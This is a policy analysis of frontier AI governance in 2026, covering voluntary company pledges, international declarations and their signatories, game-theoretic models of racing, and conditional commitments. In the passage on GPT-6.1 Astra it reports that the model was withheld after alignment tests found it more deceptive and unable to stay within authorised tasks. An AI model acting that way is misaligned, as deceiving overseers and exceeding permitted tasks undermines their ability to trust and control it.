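In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to a new model, Mythos, to selected organisations because of the model's hacking abilities. This probably cost it some sales. But by early May, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos's capabilities. In June Anthropic publicly released a model of the same class, with added safeguards. The delay of about two months gave some organisations time to repair their software but did not keep the capability off the market.

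In June the US government restrained Anthropic more abruptly, using export controls to force the company to remove its Fable and Mythos models from public access. The Center for American Progress calls this an unprecedented use of those powers. Access returned on 1 July. The withdrawal did not result from a pledge, since Anthropic had already decided that Fable was safe enough to sell.

GPT-6.1 Astra is the most interesting case because OpenAI stopped its release after the company's own tests. Reuters reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the model, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised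 tasks.

The White House accord cannot explain the decision, because the companies signed it a day after the news came out. The Seoul pledge is a better explanation, since it committed OpenAI to setting thresholds and acting on them. But Jain referred to the company's standards, which OpenAI could have had without signing a pledge. The evidence that the pledge influenced the decision would be stronger if OpenAI had published a threshold before anyone knew the model's results, and the model had then failed it.

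California's law on frontier AI may have contributed. Since January 2026, the state has been able to fine large developers up to $1 million each time they fail to follow their own published frameworks. That is a small sum for OpenAI, which takes in billions of dollars each quarter. Lawsuits were probably a greater worry. OpenAI's models had been involved in the attack on Hugging Face in July, and a class action had followed. Another incident would have weakened the company's position in court.

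OpenAI also had commercial reasons to hold the model back. Customers do not want an agent that deceives them or exceeds its instructions, and another public failure could have frightened investors. Basu reports that, the day after the news, Altman said OpenAI would delay its stock-market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". Commercial judgement and legal risk together seem enough to explain the decision, although having a written standard to cite may have helped staff win the argument.

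OpenAI also gave up little. It had already trained GPT-6.1 Astra, so it held back only the release, and in November it released GPT-6.2 Astra instead. Even if the Seoul pledge was the sole cause, the public got a new model only about a month later than planned. That delay could be valuable if the company used it to fix a dangerous fault, but a treaty on frontier development would be meant to achieve much more.

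### From pledges to laws

Defenders of voluntary commitments argue that they should be judged by their later influence on law rather than by what a company gives up straight away. Wildeford compares them to the early safety practices of airlines, which later became the basis of government rules. Once some companies have tried a practice and others have copied it, legislators can require it knowing that it works. Even before they do, a common practice can influence what courts regard as reasonable care, so a developer that ignores it may lose a negligence case.

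So far, AI companies' voluntary commitments have come before government rules. Anthropic published the first safety framework in 2023, and most of the leading Western companies had one by the Paris summit in February 2025. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published that July, asks developers of the most capable models for a safety framework and for oversight by company leadership. California passed its frontier AI law in September, and New York followed in December. The companies that made the 2023 White House commitments intended to follow them until regulations covered the same issues.

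The laws came after the pledges, but that does not prove the pledges caused them. California's legislature had earlier passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and a year later signed SB 53, which mainly requires companies to write, publish and follow their own frameworks. The pledges probably made it easier to pass a law, because the leading companies could already comply, but they also made lawmakers more likely to settle for weak requirements.

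A company that broke its published framework used to risk only embarrassment, but under the law it now risks a fine. However, the company writes the framework, so it can protect itself by promising less, as players could in Del Ponte and colleagues' experiment.

Critics can point out that the promises companies kept most often in 2023 were ones that suited them anyway, and that the 2026 accord mostly requires them to create teams and committees. Companies could also delete a promise that became inconvenient, as Google did. Some frameworks let a company relax its safeguards if a competitor goes ahead without them. Wildeford, who supports pledges as a first step, concedes that companies can withdraw from them for any reason and may face no consequences. He also doubts that there will be as much time to turn good practice into law for AI as there was for aviation.

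The defenders are right about publishing, which was rare before 2023 and is now a legal duty for the largest developers in two American states. The critics have the better case on restraint, since after three years of pledges there is no clear example of a company that cancelled or postponed a training run because of one.

### What companies can reveal about states

A state that made a national AI commitment would face different pressures from a company, not all of which would make it less reliable. Some company promises were easy to keep because customers and employees wanted the same thing. Google's staff pushed it to make its weapons pledge, and OpenAI had a commercial reason not to sell a deceptive agent. A defence ministry has no customers who would reject a model for being too good at hacking, and it would have more to lose than a month of sales if a rival government went ahead.

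Governments are also more secretive than companies. Wang and colleagues found little public evidence about security even at companies that had made voluntary commitments. A reviewer who scored states by the same method would probably give most military programmes zero on everything, without learning which ones were careless. But a government can require its companies by law to report what they are doing. Its national report could therefore be more reliable than the companies' own reports about commercial models, but much less reliable about the government's own models.

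Companies differ from states most in their exposure to law. Every company that signed a pledge knew that a government could replace it with a statute, which gave the pledge some force. Courts can also hold a company to what it has published. No legislature stands above the United States or China, and neither is likely to let a foreign court decide whether it has kept an AI pledge. If companies have given up so little while governments could regulate them, states that nobody can regulate will probably give up less, unless other states offer them something in return.

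States could still learn from the companies' record to make their commitments specific. Most signatories of the Seoul pledge produced documents because it named a document and a date, whereas Wang and colleagues had to work out what the companies had promised in the 2023 pledge. A treaty could require each state to make its developers publish their thresholds before training and report every time a model crossed one. Reviewers would then have something definite to check, and could see whether the state let the developer carry on.

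## Which states join, and where frontier AI is built

Supporters of an AI treaty modelled on the Paris Agreement expect its easy terms to attract nearly every state. No such treaty exists yet, but governments have signed six prominent declarations on AI since November 2023. Some are much more demanding than others, so the lists of signatories give some idea of how the strictness of a treaty's terms would affect which states join.

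### Six declarations in three years

The summit series began at Bletchley Park in England. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), 28 countries and the European Union agreed to study the risks of frontier AI together and to write policies that "may differ based on national circumstances". Six months later, in the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (AI Seoul Summit, 2024), ministers promised work on risk thresholds but then failed to deliver it.

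The next two summits attracted more signatures with vaguer texts. The statement of the AI Action Summit (2025) in Paris dealt mainly with access to AI, jobs and energy, and its paragraph on safety mostly praised the earlier summits. Originally, 58 countries and two regional bodies signed it, and HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* later counted 64 signatories. In New Delhi a year later, 86 countries and two international organisations endorsed a declaration that contained no concrete commitments, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala were among those that joined afterwards, and The Free Press Journal's *Global AI Cooperation Strengthens As 91 Nations Endorse New Delhi Declaration* (2026) puts the total at 91.

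Two smaller groups asked for more in the autumn of 2026. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, organised the first, which issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Its signatories want companies to face mandatory testing before release, and UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted the second group on 9 November. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories.

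| Declaration | Governments | US | China | What they agreed or called for | Share of AI computing capacity in signatory states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Joint study of frontier risks and another meeting | At least 82% |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No | Proposals for thresholds of severe risk | 72 to 90% |
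| Paris, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | No | Yes | Open, inclusive and sustainable AI | 10 to 28% |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 86 countries and two organisations | Yes | Yes | Voluntary schemes, such as pooling research | At least 82% |
| Call for Control, September 2026 | 20 countries and the European Commission | No | No | Mandatory tests, shared incident reports, perhaps a new institution | At most 18% |
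| Paris Declaration, November 2026 | 9 countries | No | No | Test results in a common format, national safety standards, early warnings | At most 18% |

The last column applies Epoch AI's estimate (72 per cent for the United States and about 10 per cent for China) to every row, so the result depends almost entirely on whether those two countries signed. Coverage fell by at least 54 percentage points even as the number of countries rose from 28 to 58.

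### Do demanding texts put states off?

The two texts with the most signatories required the least, and the one with the fewest was among the most demanding. This fits the expected trade-off between participation and depth, but much of the pattern reflects who attended each meeting. The Bletchley signatories were the governments that attended the British summit. About 50 people took part in Macron's meeting, many of them executives and researchers, so it could not have produced 86 signatures.

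Bletchley and Seoul are easier to compare, because 25 of the 28 countries that signed at Bletchley signed again at Seoul. Brazil, Ireland and China did not. The number of signatories hardly changed when ministers moved from studying risks to defining thresholds, but China, one of the two countries that mattered most, was no longer among them.

China's record suggests that a text's demands affect whether China signs it. China signed the three texts on research, inclusion or voluntary cooperation, but not the three on thresholds, mandatory testing or national safety standards. France hosted meetings in Paris in both 2025 and 2026, under the same president, and China signed only the vaguer of the two texts. The evidence is thin, though, since a government may also stay out because nobody consulted it.

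The American record depends more on who is president. The Biden administration signed both declarations put to it, including the fairly specific one in Seoul. The Trump administration refused to sign in Paris in 2025, although that statement required almost nothing, but later signed in New Delhi. Nawar, in *Global AI governance at a crossroads*, attributes the difference to the Paris text making supranational constraints possible, while the New Delhi declaration stayed voluntary. The Paris text was also non-binding, but it committed participants to starting the UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue, which may have been enough to deter Washington.

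A state may also refuse to sign a text because it is too weak. Britain, which had hosted the first summit, stayed out of the 2025 statement too, and a government spokesperson complained that it contained little on global governance. In November 2026, Britain signed the more specific Paris Declaration.

Governments also seem to prefer initiatives that they or their friends lead. France, Japan and the United Kingdom had not signed the Call for Control a day after its launch, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. That week the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he wanted to broker a global agreement of his own when Britain takes over the G20 presidency. Seven weeks later all three countries signed the Paris Declaration, which mentions the Call approvingly. But only five of the 20 countries that launched the Call signed the Declaration,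 and Germany, Spain and Singapore were among those that did not. The two lists together contain 24 countries, which is probably a better guide to how many governments want stronger rules than either list alone.

All of this is weak evidence of how many states would join a pledge-and-review treaty. Signing a declaration creates no duty to report, so it is easier than joining even the most permissive treaty. The EU is the only signatory to have ratified the Council of Europe's AI convention.

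### The closest thing to self-set pledges

The Paris Declaration of November 2026 resembles pledge-and-review more than the other five do. Signatories commit to comply strictly with safety standards that "competent national authorities" establish or recognise, so each country can choose its own. They also agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standardised format and to put testing tools in a shared public repository. Policymakers promise confidential channels for whistleblowers. The declaration includes no deadline for publishing anything, no review of what each government has done and no duty to tighten the standards.

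Developers also commit to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to have a way of shutting down models within their control, including during training. Covering training is unusual, because most promises about AI safety apply only from release. But developers support outside evaluation only "where appropriate" and in line with existing arrangements. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, notes that there are no shared limits on risk and reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the text is too weak.

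Even on these terms, the United States and China did not join. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussion but did not sign. This is evidence against the idea that letting states set their own standards will bring in the governments that matter, though this French-led declaration, which openly demanded verification of frontier models, is only one test of that idea.

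OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft all signed, which makes the declaration look stronger because it covers some of the most capable American developers without their government's consent. Google and Meta did not sign, and neither did any Chinese company. A company's signature is easier to obtain than a state's, but it cannot replace one. If the US government told OpenAI to train a model for the military, the company could not cite a promise made in Paris as a legal reason to refuse.

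### Eighteen per cent

Climate agreements lose much less when their two largest actors leave. The figures for emissions here are approximate.

| | United States | China | All other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI computing capacity added since 2022 | 72% | 10% | 18% |
| Yearly greenhouse gas emissions | 12% | 28% | 60% |

An AI treaty without the United States and China would cover less than a fifth of the world's computing capacity, whereas a climate treaty without them would still cover most of the world's emissions. Kyoto's targets covered a larger share of emissions than that fifth, and their narrow coverage was still one reason governments abandoned its design.

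The Paris Agreement kept most of its coverage when the United States left, but an AI treaty joined by every country except the United States would cover only 28 per cent of computing capacity.

Even 18 per cent probably overstates how much frontier development the other countries could restrain. That capacity is spread across many data centres, some owned by American companies, and a frontier developer needs a great deal of it for a single model. Counts of finished models also suggest this. Stanford University's AI Index lists 40 notable models from American institutions in 2024, 15 from Chinese institutions and three from all of Europe. The index defines "notable" broadly, and the companies with the strongest models today, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are all American. Britain could restrain somewhat more than its share of chips suggests, because Google runs its main AI laboratory from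 London.

China's 10 per cent share may understate its importance. Chinese developers get good results from fewer chips and publish the weights of many of their best models for anyone to download. A treaty that left out China would therefore miss the models that spread most easily, just as one without the United States would miss most of the frontier.

### What Washington and Beijing have said

President Trump said at the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026, a day after the Call for Control, that his government was wholly opposed to any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, as The New Indian Express' *Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence', rejects international regulation of AI* (2026) reports. He promised to encourage the technology rather than rein it in, but Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reports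 that he also spoke of watching it closely and leading safely and responsibly. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had already told the Security Council a year earlier that the United States rejected centralised control of AI by international bodies.

Pledge-and-review could in principle meet this objection, because each government writes its own pledge and so keeps control of it. The Obama administration accepted the Paris Agreement on that basis. But an American official who feared that self-set AI pledges would become obligations could now cite the International Court of Justice's opinion on climate plans.

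The comparison with climate policy is also a political handicap. In the same speech, Trump ridiculed people who warn about AI by saying they were the ones who had warned about global warming. In Washington, supporters of the design would be wise not to call it an AI Paris Agreement.

Trump objects to outside control, but not to every kind of cooperation. His administration signed the New Delhi declaration, sent Bessent to Macron's meeting and opened a dialogue with China. It would more easily accept exchanging information with a few other governments than a treaty body that could publish a finding against the United States.

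China is publicly much more supportive of international institutions. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 supports discussions within the United Nations on an international body to govern AI. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, which China offered to host in Shanghai. An action plan published at the same time backed the UN's scientific panel and the Global Dialogue. The 2023 initiative also opposes exclusive groups and unilateral measures that disrupt the supply of AI technology, a clear reference to American export controls.

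These positions suit China. It can count on support from many developing countries in the United Nations, and because neither of the new UN bodies can inspect a Chinese laboratory, it can support them and criticise American controls without accepting any limits itself. The same positions make it likely that China would join a universal treaty that respected national sovereignty, especially one that helped developing countries. It would probably pledge what it already does, since it could submit its existing domestic AI rules as its national commitment. The United States under Trump would probably refuse to join.

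### Do the other 190 states matter?

The sceptical answer follows from the two-state version of Harstad's model. If 180 countries without a frontier developer promised never to train a model above 10^27 operations, the treaty would not reduce the amount of frontier AI.

Wide membership can also change what members discuss. Governments at Bletchley discussed catastrophic risks from frontier models. By New Delhi the number of countries had tripled, and the text of the AI Impact Summit (2026) opens with sharing the benefits of AI with all of humanity. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, also warned the General Assembly that the benefits could be unevenly shared. Countries with little access to AI have good reasons to care more about getting it than about slowing it down. But a treaty conference with 190 delegations would probably spend most of its time on access and technical help, and under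 a consensus rule a handful of them could block the rest, as oil exporters did in Antalya.

Supporters of broad membership reply that it would give a treaty more legitimacy, because a failure in one country's laboratory could harm people everywhere and everyone should therefore have a say. Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, complained at the General Assembly that a few technology companies were bypassing the UN and its scientific panel. Broad support might also help to fill the gap in customary law on developing dangerous AI. If most states adopted similar rules because they considered them obligatory, those rules could eventually bind states that had not signed. But courts look especially at the practice of the states most affected, and a state that objects persistently while a rule is forming can usually escape it. Trump's speech is good evidence of such an objection.

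Market pressure is more practical. The signatories of the Call for Control include Germany, Spain, Canada, Australia and Singapore, as well as the European Commission. If they all banned the sale of untested models, most commercial developers would test their models rather than leave those markets. The European Union can already enforce much of such a ban through its AI Act, though not for models that companies or armies keep to themselves.

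Several smaller countries also control things that frontier developers need. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing chips. Taiwan makes most of the chips, and South Korean companies make much of the memory that goes with them. The United Arab Emirates and Norway, which both have signatories to the Call, host large data centre projects involving OpenAI. The Netherlands signed both 2026 texts, and Japan, which supplies chipmaking equipment and materials, signed the second.

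These countries could have real influence over frontier AI if they acted together, but using it would be difficult. The Dutch government already keeps ASML's most advanced machines out of China. Most of its unused leverage is against the United States, but ASML depends on American components and the Netherlands depends on the United States for its defence. South Korea signed neither of the 2026 declarations in its original form. Taiwan is not a UN member, so it could not easily join a UN treaty. A country that hosts data centres can impose conditions on them, but the company can usually move its most sensitive training back home.

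### Rules before the models spread

The best reply is that countries with much less computing power could match today's frontier models within a few years. Suppose a country has one hundredth of the computing power used for today's largest training run. If researchers make training 3 times more efficient each year, the country could train an equally capable model in about 4.2 years without buying more chips, because 3^4.2 is about 100. At 10 times a year, it would take two years. More capable models would exist by then, but the country's model would still be dangerous if it could help someone make a biological weapon.

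Open-weight models could spread faster, since another country only has to download them. The Paris Declaration acknowledges that people can remove a published model's safeguards, but it also aims to preserve the benefits of open models. A treaty on training would do little about a model that is already public. Many more governments would need laws on how companies host such models, how they respond to misuse, and whom they notify of incidents.

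States may accept such rules more readily before they have anything to give up. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 depended partly on this. Most of its members renounced nuclear weapons long before they could have built any, and the promise made it harder for later governments to start. The treaty did not stop the countries that wanted the weapons most, as India, Pakistan and Israel did not join and built them. But it gave its members a common rule and inspectors to check compliance.

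Self-set pledges would waste some of this advantage. A government with no developers could pledge a strict ceiling, then raise it when a local company wanted to train a larger model, unless drafters had found a workable rule against weakening pledges. A fixed set of minimum duties for every state would be safer. Each government could be required to find out about large training runs in its territory, make developers report serious incidents and have some power to stop a model from operating. Most countries could accept those duties without giving up anything they are doing now.

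### Which benefits need a treaty of self-set pledges

Legitimacy needs broad participation, but the United Nations can already give every country a voice. Market pressure needs a few large markets with similar testing rules, which they can coordinate without a new treaty. Using control over chips requires perhaps half a dozen supplier countries to agree on matching export rules. If each set its own, a developer would buy from the most lenient.

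A treaty clearly needs wide membership only if its purpose is to get rules in place before capabilities spread, and a common minimum would serve that purpose better than self-set pledges. Such a minimum might deter some states, but the Call for Control suggests that it would not deter all of them. Its signatories include Kenya, Kazakhstan, Moldova and South Africa as well as rich countries, and they asked for stronger rules than another New Delhi declaration would have given them.

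Self-set pledges make more sense for the few governments with frontier developers, because these governments will not let others decide their limits. But they do not need 190 partners to exchange pledges. *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026) reports that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, has proposed a "technology stability" body to help set norms. Carney once chaired the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial rules among the major economies, including the United States and China, without a treaty. A body of that size could include every country with a frontier developer and the main chip suppliers, and meet far more often than a universal conference.

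A treaty could combine a short list of fixed duties for every state with separate limits for the countries that host frontier developers. If it relied only on self-set pledges, Kenya and the United States would be equally free to promise nothing, although Kenya's restraint would make almost no difference to frontier AI today.

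## Pledges conditional on what rivals do

Separate limits for the countries that host frontier developers would be difficult because neither the United States nor China wants to slow down alone. A *conditional commitment* is a pledge that takes effect, or grows, only if other named parties act. It lets a state offer restraint without risking having to slow down alone. Whether the offer works depends on what each state would do once the other had accepted.

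### Two games that differ in one number

Suppose two states, A and B, each decide whether to restrain their developers or race. The numbers show how good each outcome is for the two states, with A's payoff first.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 6, 6 | 0, 8 |
| A races | 8, 0 | 3, 3 |

If B restrains, A gets 8 by racing and 6 by restraining. If B races, A gets 3 by racing and 0 by restraining. A does better by racing either way, and so does B. In this prisoner's dilemma, both race and get 3 each, although they would get 6 each if both restrained.

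A government might value racing alone at 4 instead of 8 because it thinks a race is dangerous even for the winner. One reason, according to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), is that a country that races has less time for safety research on its models at each level of capability.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 6, 6 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 3, 3 |

In this second game, A wants to restrain if B does, but still fears restraining alone. If A thinks B will restrain with probability *p*, its expected payoff is 6*p* from restraint and 4*p* + 3(1 − *p*) from racing. Restraint is better only if *p* is at least 0.6. Two governments that both prefer mutual restraint can end up racing because each thinks the other is only 50% likely to restrain.

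A conditional pledge solves that problem. A promises to hold back if B does, B accepts, and neither gains by backing out. In the first game, B can accept and then get 8 instead of 6 by secretly racing, so the pledge fails unless something changes the payoffs. An expected penalty of 3 would be enough, because B would then get only 5 by racing alone.

The collapse of the deal itself penalizes cheating. Suppose the payoffs in the first table are monthly and the agreement has no end date. A side that cheats gains 2 a month until the other finds out, then loses 3 a month because both are racing. If detection takes six months, four months of renewed racing wipe out the gain. But this assumes that the cheat's head start fades. If six months of secret progress gave it a permanent lead, the other side's return to racing would come too late to undo it.

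Researchers disagree about which game describes AI competition. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes that a catastrophe would harm both players whichever of them caused it. In its model, that harm doesn't affect either player's choice between racing and holding back, so both race however bad the catastrophe would be. This reasoning is persuasive if a player expects its rival to race anyway, since holding back would then reduce the risk very little, but less so if the two can hold back together.

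In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), whether rivals can sustain restraint depends on the size of the risk. Two firms each choose a speed between a full stop and a full race. Once the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. If the danger is low, racing is an equilibrium and tied firms cannot sustain permanent restraint. If the danger is greater, tied firms may pause while they are only a little beyond the safe level but race once they are far beyond it. An agreement may therefore be easier to reach early. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), summarising the model, notes that hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain.

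### How a close race reduces safety

Developers who neither stop nor race at full speed can choose how much safety to give up for speed. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice. Each team has a capability *c* and picks a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first, and its AI avoids disaster with probability *s*. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 1, a rival's safe victory is as bad for a team as a disaster.

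Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader is ahead by *d*. If the leader chooses *s*, the runner-up can just overtake it by choosing *s* − *d*. The runner-up would then expect a payoff of *s* − *d*, compared with *s*(1 − *e*) if it let the leader win. It has no reason to overtake as long as

*s* − *d* ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), or *s* ≤ *d*/*e*.

The leader therefore sets its safety at *d*/*e*, or at 1 if its lead is large enough. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the chance of avoiding disaster is 40 per cent. At full enmity it is 20 per cent. If capabilities fall at random between 0 and 1, the average chance of disaster is as follows:

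| Enmity | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 42% | 67% |
| 1 | 67% | 83% |

The main result is that more teams and more enmity increase the danger. The percentages come from an artificial scale and don't predict anything about real AI, but the direction of both effects makes sense, because more teams usually narrow the gap between the first two, and more enmity makes the runner-up more willing to take risks.

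Armstrong and his co-authors also found, to their surprise, that teams take more risks when they know more about one another's capabilities. This is awkward for pledge-and-review, which is supposed to work through disclosure. A government that learned from a report that its rival was only slightly ahead could be more inclined to cut corners. Disclosure is more likely to help if it shows whether a rival is keeping to a limit.

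In the model, a large lead leaves room for caution, which supports those who think the United States could slow down without waiting for anyone. *America First* asks whether it could, since the case for coordination assumes that China would otherwise overtake the United States. A commentary from LawAI argues that rough parity is better for a deal, because both countries then have to take the possibility of losing seriously. These views are compatible, since the first is about slowing down alone and the second is about reaching an agreement. The hardest case is probably a small lead that the leader hopes to extend and the follower hopes to close.

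### Climate offers that waited for others

Governments have tried conditional pledges in climate policy. In 2007 the European Union promised to cut emissions by 20 per cent from 1990 levels by 2020 whatever anyone else did. It offered to raise the cut to 30 per cent "provided that other developed countries commit themselves to comparable emission reductions" and the more advanced developing countries contributed adequately. It repeated the offer after the Copenhagen climate summit but never formally moved to 30 per cent.

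The EU's conditional offer to cut emissions by 30 per cent instead of 20 had little leverage. The extra cut was roughly half a billion tonnes a year, about 1 per cent of global emissions, so no American or Chinese government would have changed its energy policy to get it. The EU could also afford the cut it was withholding. The European Commission estimated in 2010 that a 30 per cent cut would cost only €11 billion a year more than it had originally expected to pay for 20 per cent. Helped by the pandemic, EU emissions in 2020 were about 31 per cent below the 1990 level, which met the conditional target even though no one had met the condition.

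At Copenhagen, Australia offered to cut emissions by 5 per cent from 2000 levels unconditionally. It would cut them by up to 15 per cent if major developing economies promised to restrain their emissions substantially and advanced economies took on "commitments comparable to Australia's", and by 25 per cent if the world agreed on a deal capable of stabilising greenhouse gases at 450 parts per million or lower. In 2014 the Climate Change Authority, the government's independent adviser, concluded that the conditions for going beyond 5 per cent had been met. The government had not promised to accept anyone's assessment of the conditions, and it kept the target at 5 per cent.

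Under the Paris Agreement, most conditions are about money. Indonesia's first NDC promised to keep 2030 emissions 29 per cent below a forecast, or up to 41 per cent below it with international support. Such pledges depend on receiving help, whereas the European offer depended on others matching its restraint. They usually don't name a donor, so no particular government is responsible when the money doesn't arrive. Rich countries had promised to provide $100 billion a year by 2020 but didn't reach that total until 2022. A developing country that missed its conditional target could blame the donors, and a donor could reply that the country had never specified what it needed from whom.

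An AI offer could have much more leverage than the EU's. The United States and China would each value the other's restraint highly, China especially, so either government might change its plans to get it. But words like "comparable" and "adequate" would be at least as hard to apply to AI, which has no common unit of measurement.

### One commitment for everyone

In October 2015 the physicist David MacKay and the economists Peter Cramton, Axel Ockenfels and Steven Stoft proposed a stricter form of reciprocity in a *Nature* article, *Price carbon — I will if you will*. They argued that a patchwork of individual pledges would encourage free riding, and that governments should instead negotiate a single commitment that applied to all of them.

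Suppose ten players have $10 each, and a referee doubles whatever they put in a pot and divides it equally among them. A player who adds a dollar gets 20 cents back, so a selfish player pledges nothing. But if the lowest pledge applies to everyone, a player who raises it by a dollar gets $2 back, because the other nine also pay a dollar more. Each player then does best to pledge all $10, and each ends up with $20. Schmidt and Ockenfels's experiment with unequal players found a similar advantage from applying the lowest pledge to everyone.

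MacKay and his co-authors chose a carbon price as the common commitment because it is one number. Governments that negotiate emissions limits have to agree on a different limit for each country, and each wants a generous one. A government could keep the revenue from its own carbon price, and rich countries would pay poorer ones to accept the deal. Players in the game cannot pledge $10 and put in $2, but a government could adopt the price and quietly offset it with fuel subsidies. A common commitment makes it easier to agree on restraint but still needs enforcement.

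For AI, the common number could be a waiting period between the completion of a frontier model and its use to develop the next one. Each state could name the longest wait it would accept if the others accepted the same, and the shortest wait named would apply to all. States would still set their own pledges, but each would get the same restraint from the others in return. However, the most reluctant government would determine the wait, as it would with a uniform ceiling on compute.

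### Promises that lapse if a competitor goes ahead

Some companies instead promise restraint but reserve the right to relax it if a competitor is less careful. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it handles dangerous capabilities, to allow it to adjust its own requirements if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". OpenAI would first have to confirm rigorously that the risk had changed, and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

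These conditions are better than an unrestricted right to match a competitor's weaker safeguards. But OpenAI decides whether another company's safeguards are comparable, and it may know little about them. Keeping stronger safeguards than the competitor also guarantees very little if the competitor has almost none. One careless company could allow every company with such a clause to weaken its safeguards until they are only slightly stronger than the careless company's.

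Anthropic had promised to stop training more capable models if it did not have adequate safeguards ready. Version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, replaced this with a weaker promise to delay development if Anthropic both had a significant lead and considered the risk of catastrophe significant. The policy's stated reason is that if a careful company stopped alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

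That fear is the payoff of 0 for restraining alone. A lead is also a sensible condition in the Armstrong model, since the leader can take some precautions and still stay ahead. But if two companies are about level, neither has a significant lead, so neither has to delay, and the model predicts the most danger in this case. A promise that depended on the other company's conduct would cover it better than one that depends on the company's own position.

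### Three rivals agree to slow down

On 12 September 2026 the heads of three competing companies publicly agreed that AI should advance more slowly. Amodei started the exchange with an essay proposing embedded evaluators first, then limits that companies in democracies would adopt together, and finally coordination with authoritarian governments. Altman replied within hours, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" (reproduced in Reece 2026, *Pacing the frontier*), and Elon Musk, who heads xAI, wrote, "Dario is right."

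Only the first step was unconditional. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". He noted that some agreements between companies would be legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts what rivals can agree to. According to ABC News, Altman thought OpenAI could start addressing safety without waiting for legislation or an exemption from competition law. All three showed willingness, but none said how much he would slow down, by when, or what he needed the others to do first, so nobody could have used their statements to show that a company had broken its word.

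Amodei's most ambitious idea for a deal with China is a "speed limit" on models that develop improved versions of themselves. He argues that slowing from extremely fast to somewhat fast "gives up relatively little strategic advantage". If he is right, the countries are in something like the second game, where racing alone isn't worth much more than 4. President Trump treated the situation as the first game. *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026) recounts that Trump rejected pacing as a gift to China and called the premise a "sick conspiracy" on 14 September.

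The Chinese response was also hostile. That day, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun warned against "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" when asked about Amodei's view of China. Chinese analysts said in Global Times' *US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown actually pose real risks* (2026) that the leading companies wanted to turn a temporary advantage into permanent barriers. The article pointed out that Anthropic was preparing a huge stock-market listing and buying computing power for years ahead, and that OpenAI had just released GPT-6 Astra.

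Global Times is a state-run newspaper with an interest in making the executives look insincere, but its strongest objection doesn't depend on their motives. Amodei wanted China to accept limits on speed while the United States kept its controls on advanced chips. Mutual restraint on those terms might keep China behind indefinitely. In the second table, that could lower B's payoff from mutual restraint from 6 to 2, which is less than the 3 it gets when both race, so B would prefer that both race.

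Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, agrees that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. He wants Washington to be ready to threaten economic pressure, which he calls throttling, to encourage a mutual deal. A threat would work by lowering B's payoff from racing to below 2. An offer, such as relaxing some chip controls in return for verified restraint, could instead raise B's payoff from restraint to above 3. A deal reached through an offer seems more likely to last, because a government that signs under threat has a reason to leave once it can make its own chips.

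On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei again rejected a pause and still favoured "holding the line on export controls", but he also described steps Anthropic was taking alone. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and that it is delaying the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei wants the law to require everyone to wait 60 to 90 days.

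Anthropic's pledge has the same structure as the EU's offer. The company would take a small step alone, and one four to six times larger if everyone had to take it. This is more specific than anything the three executives said in September. The training delay is real restraint if Anthropic would otherwise have started on time, but it came with the new promise, so it does not show that an older one worked. Anthropic could also drop its waiting period as soon as a competitor got ahead.

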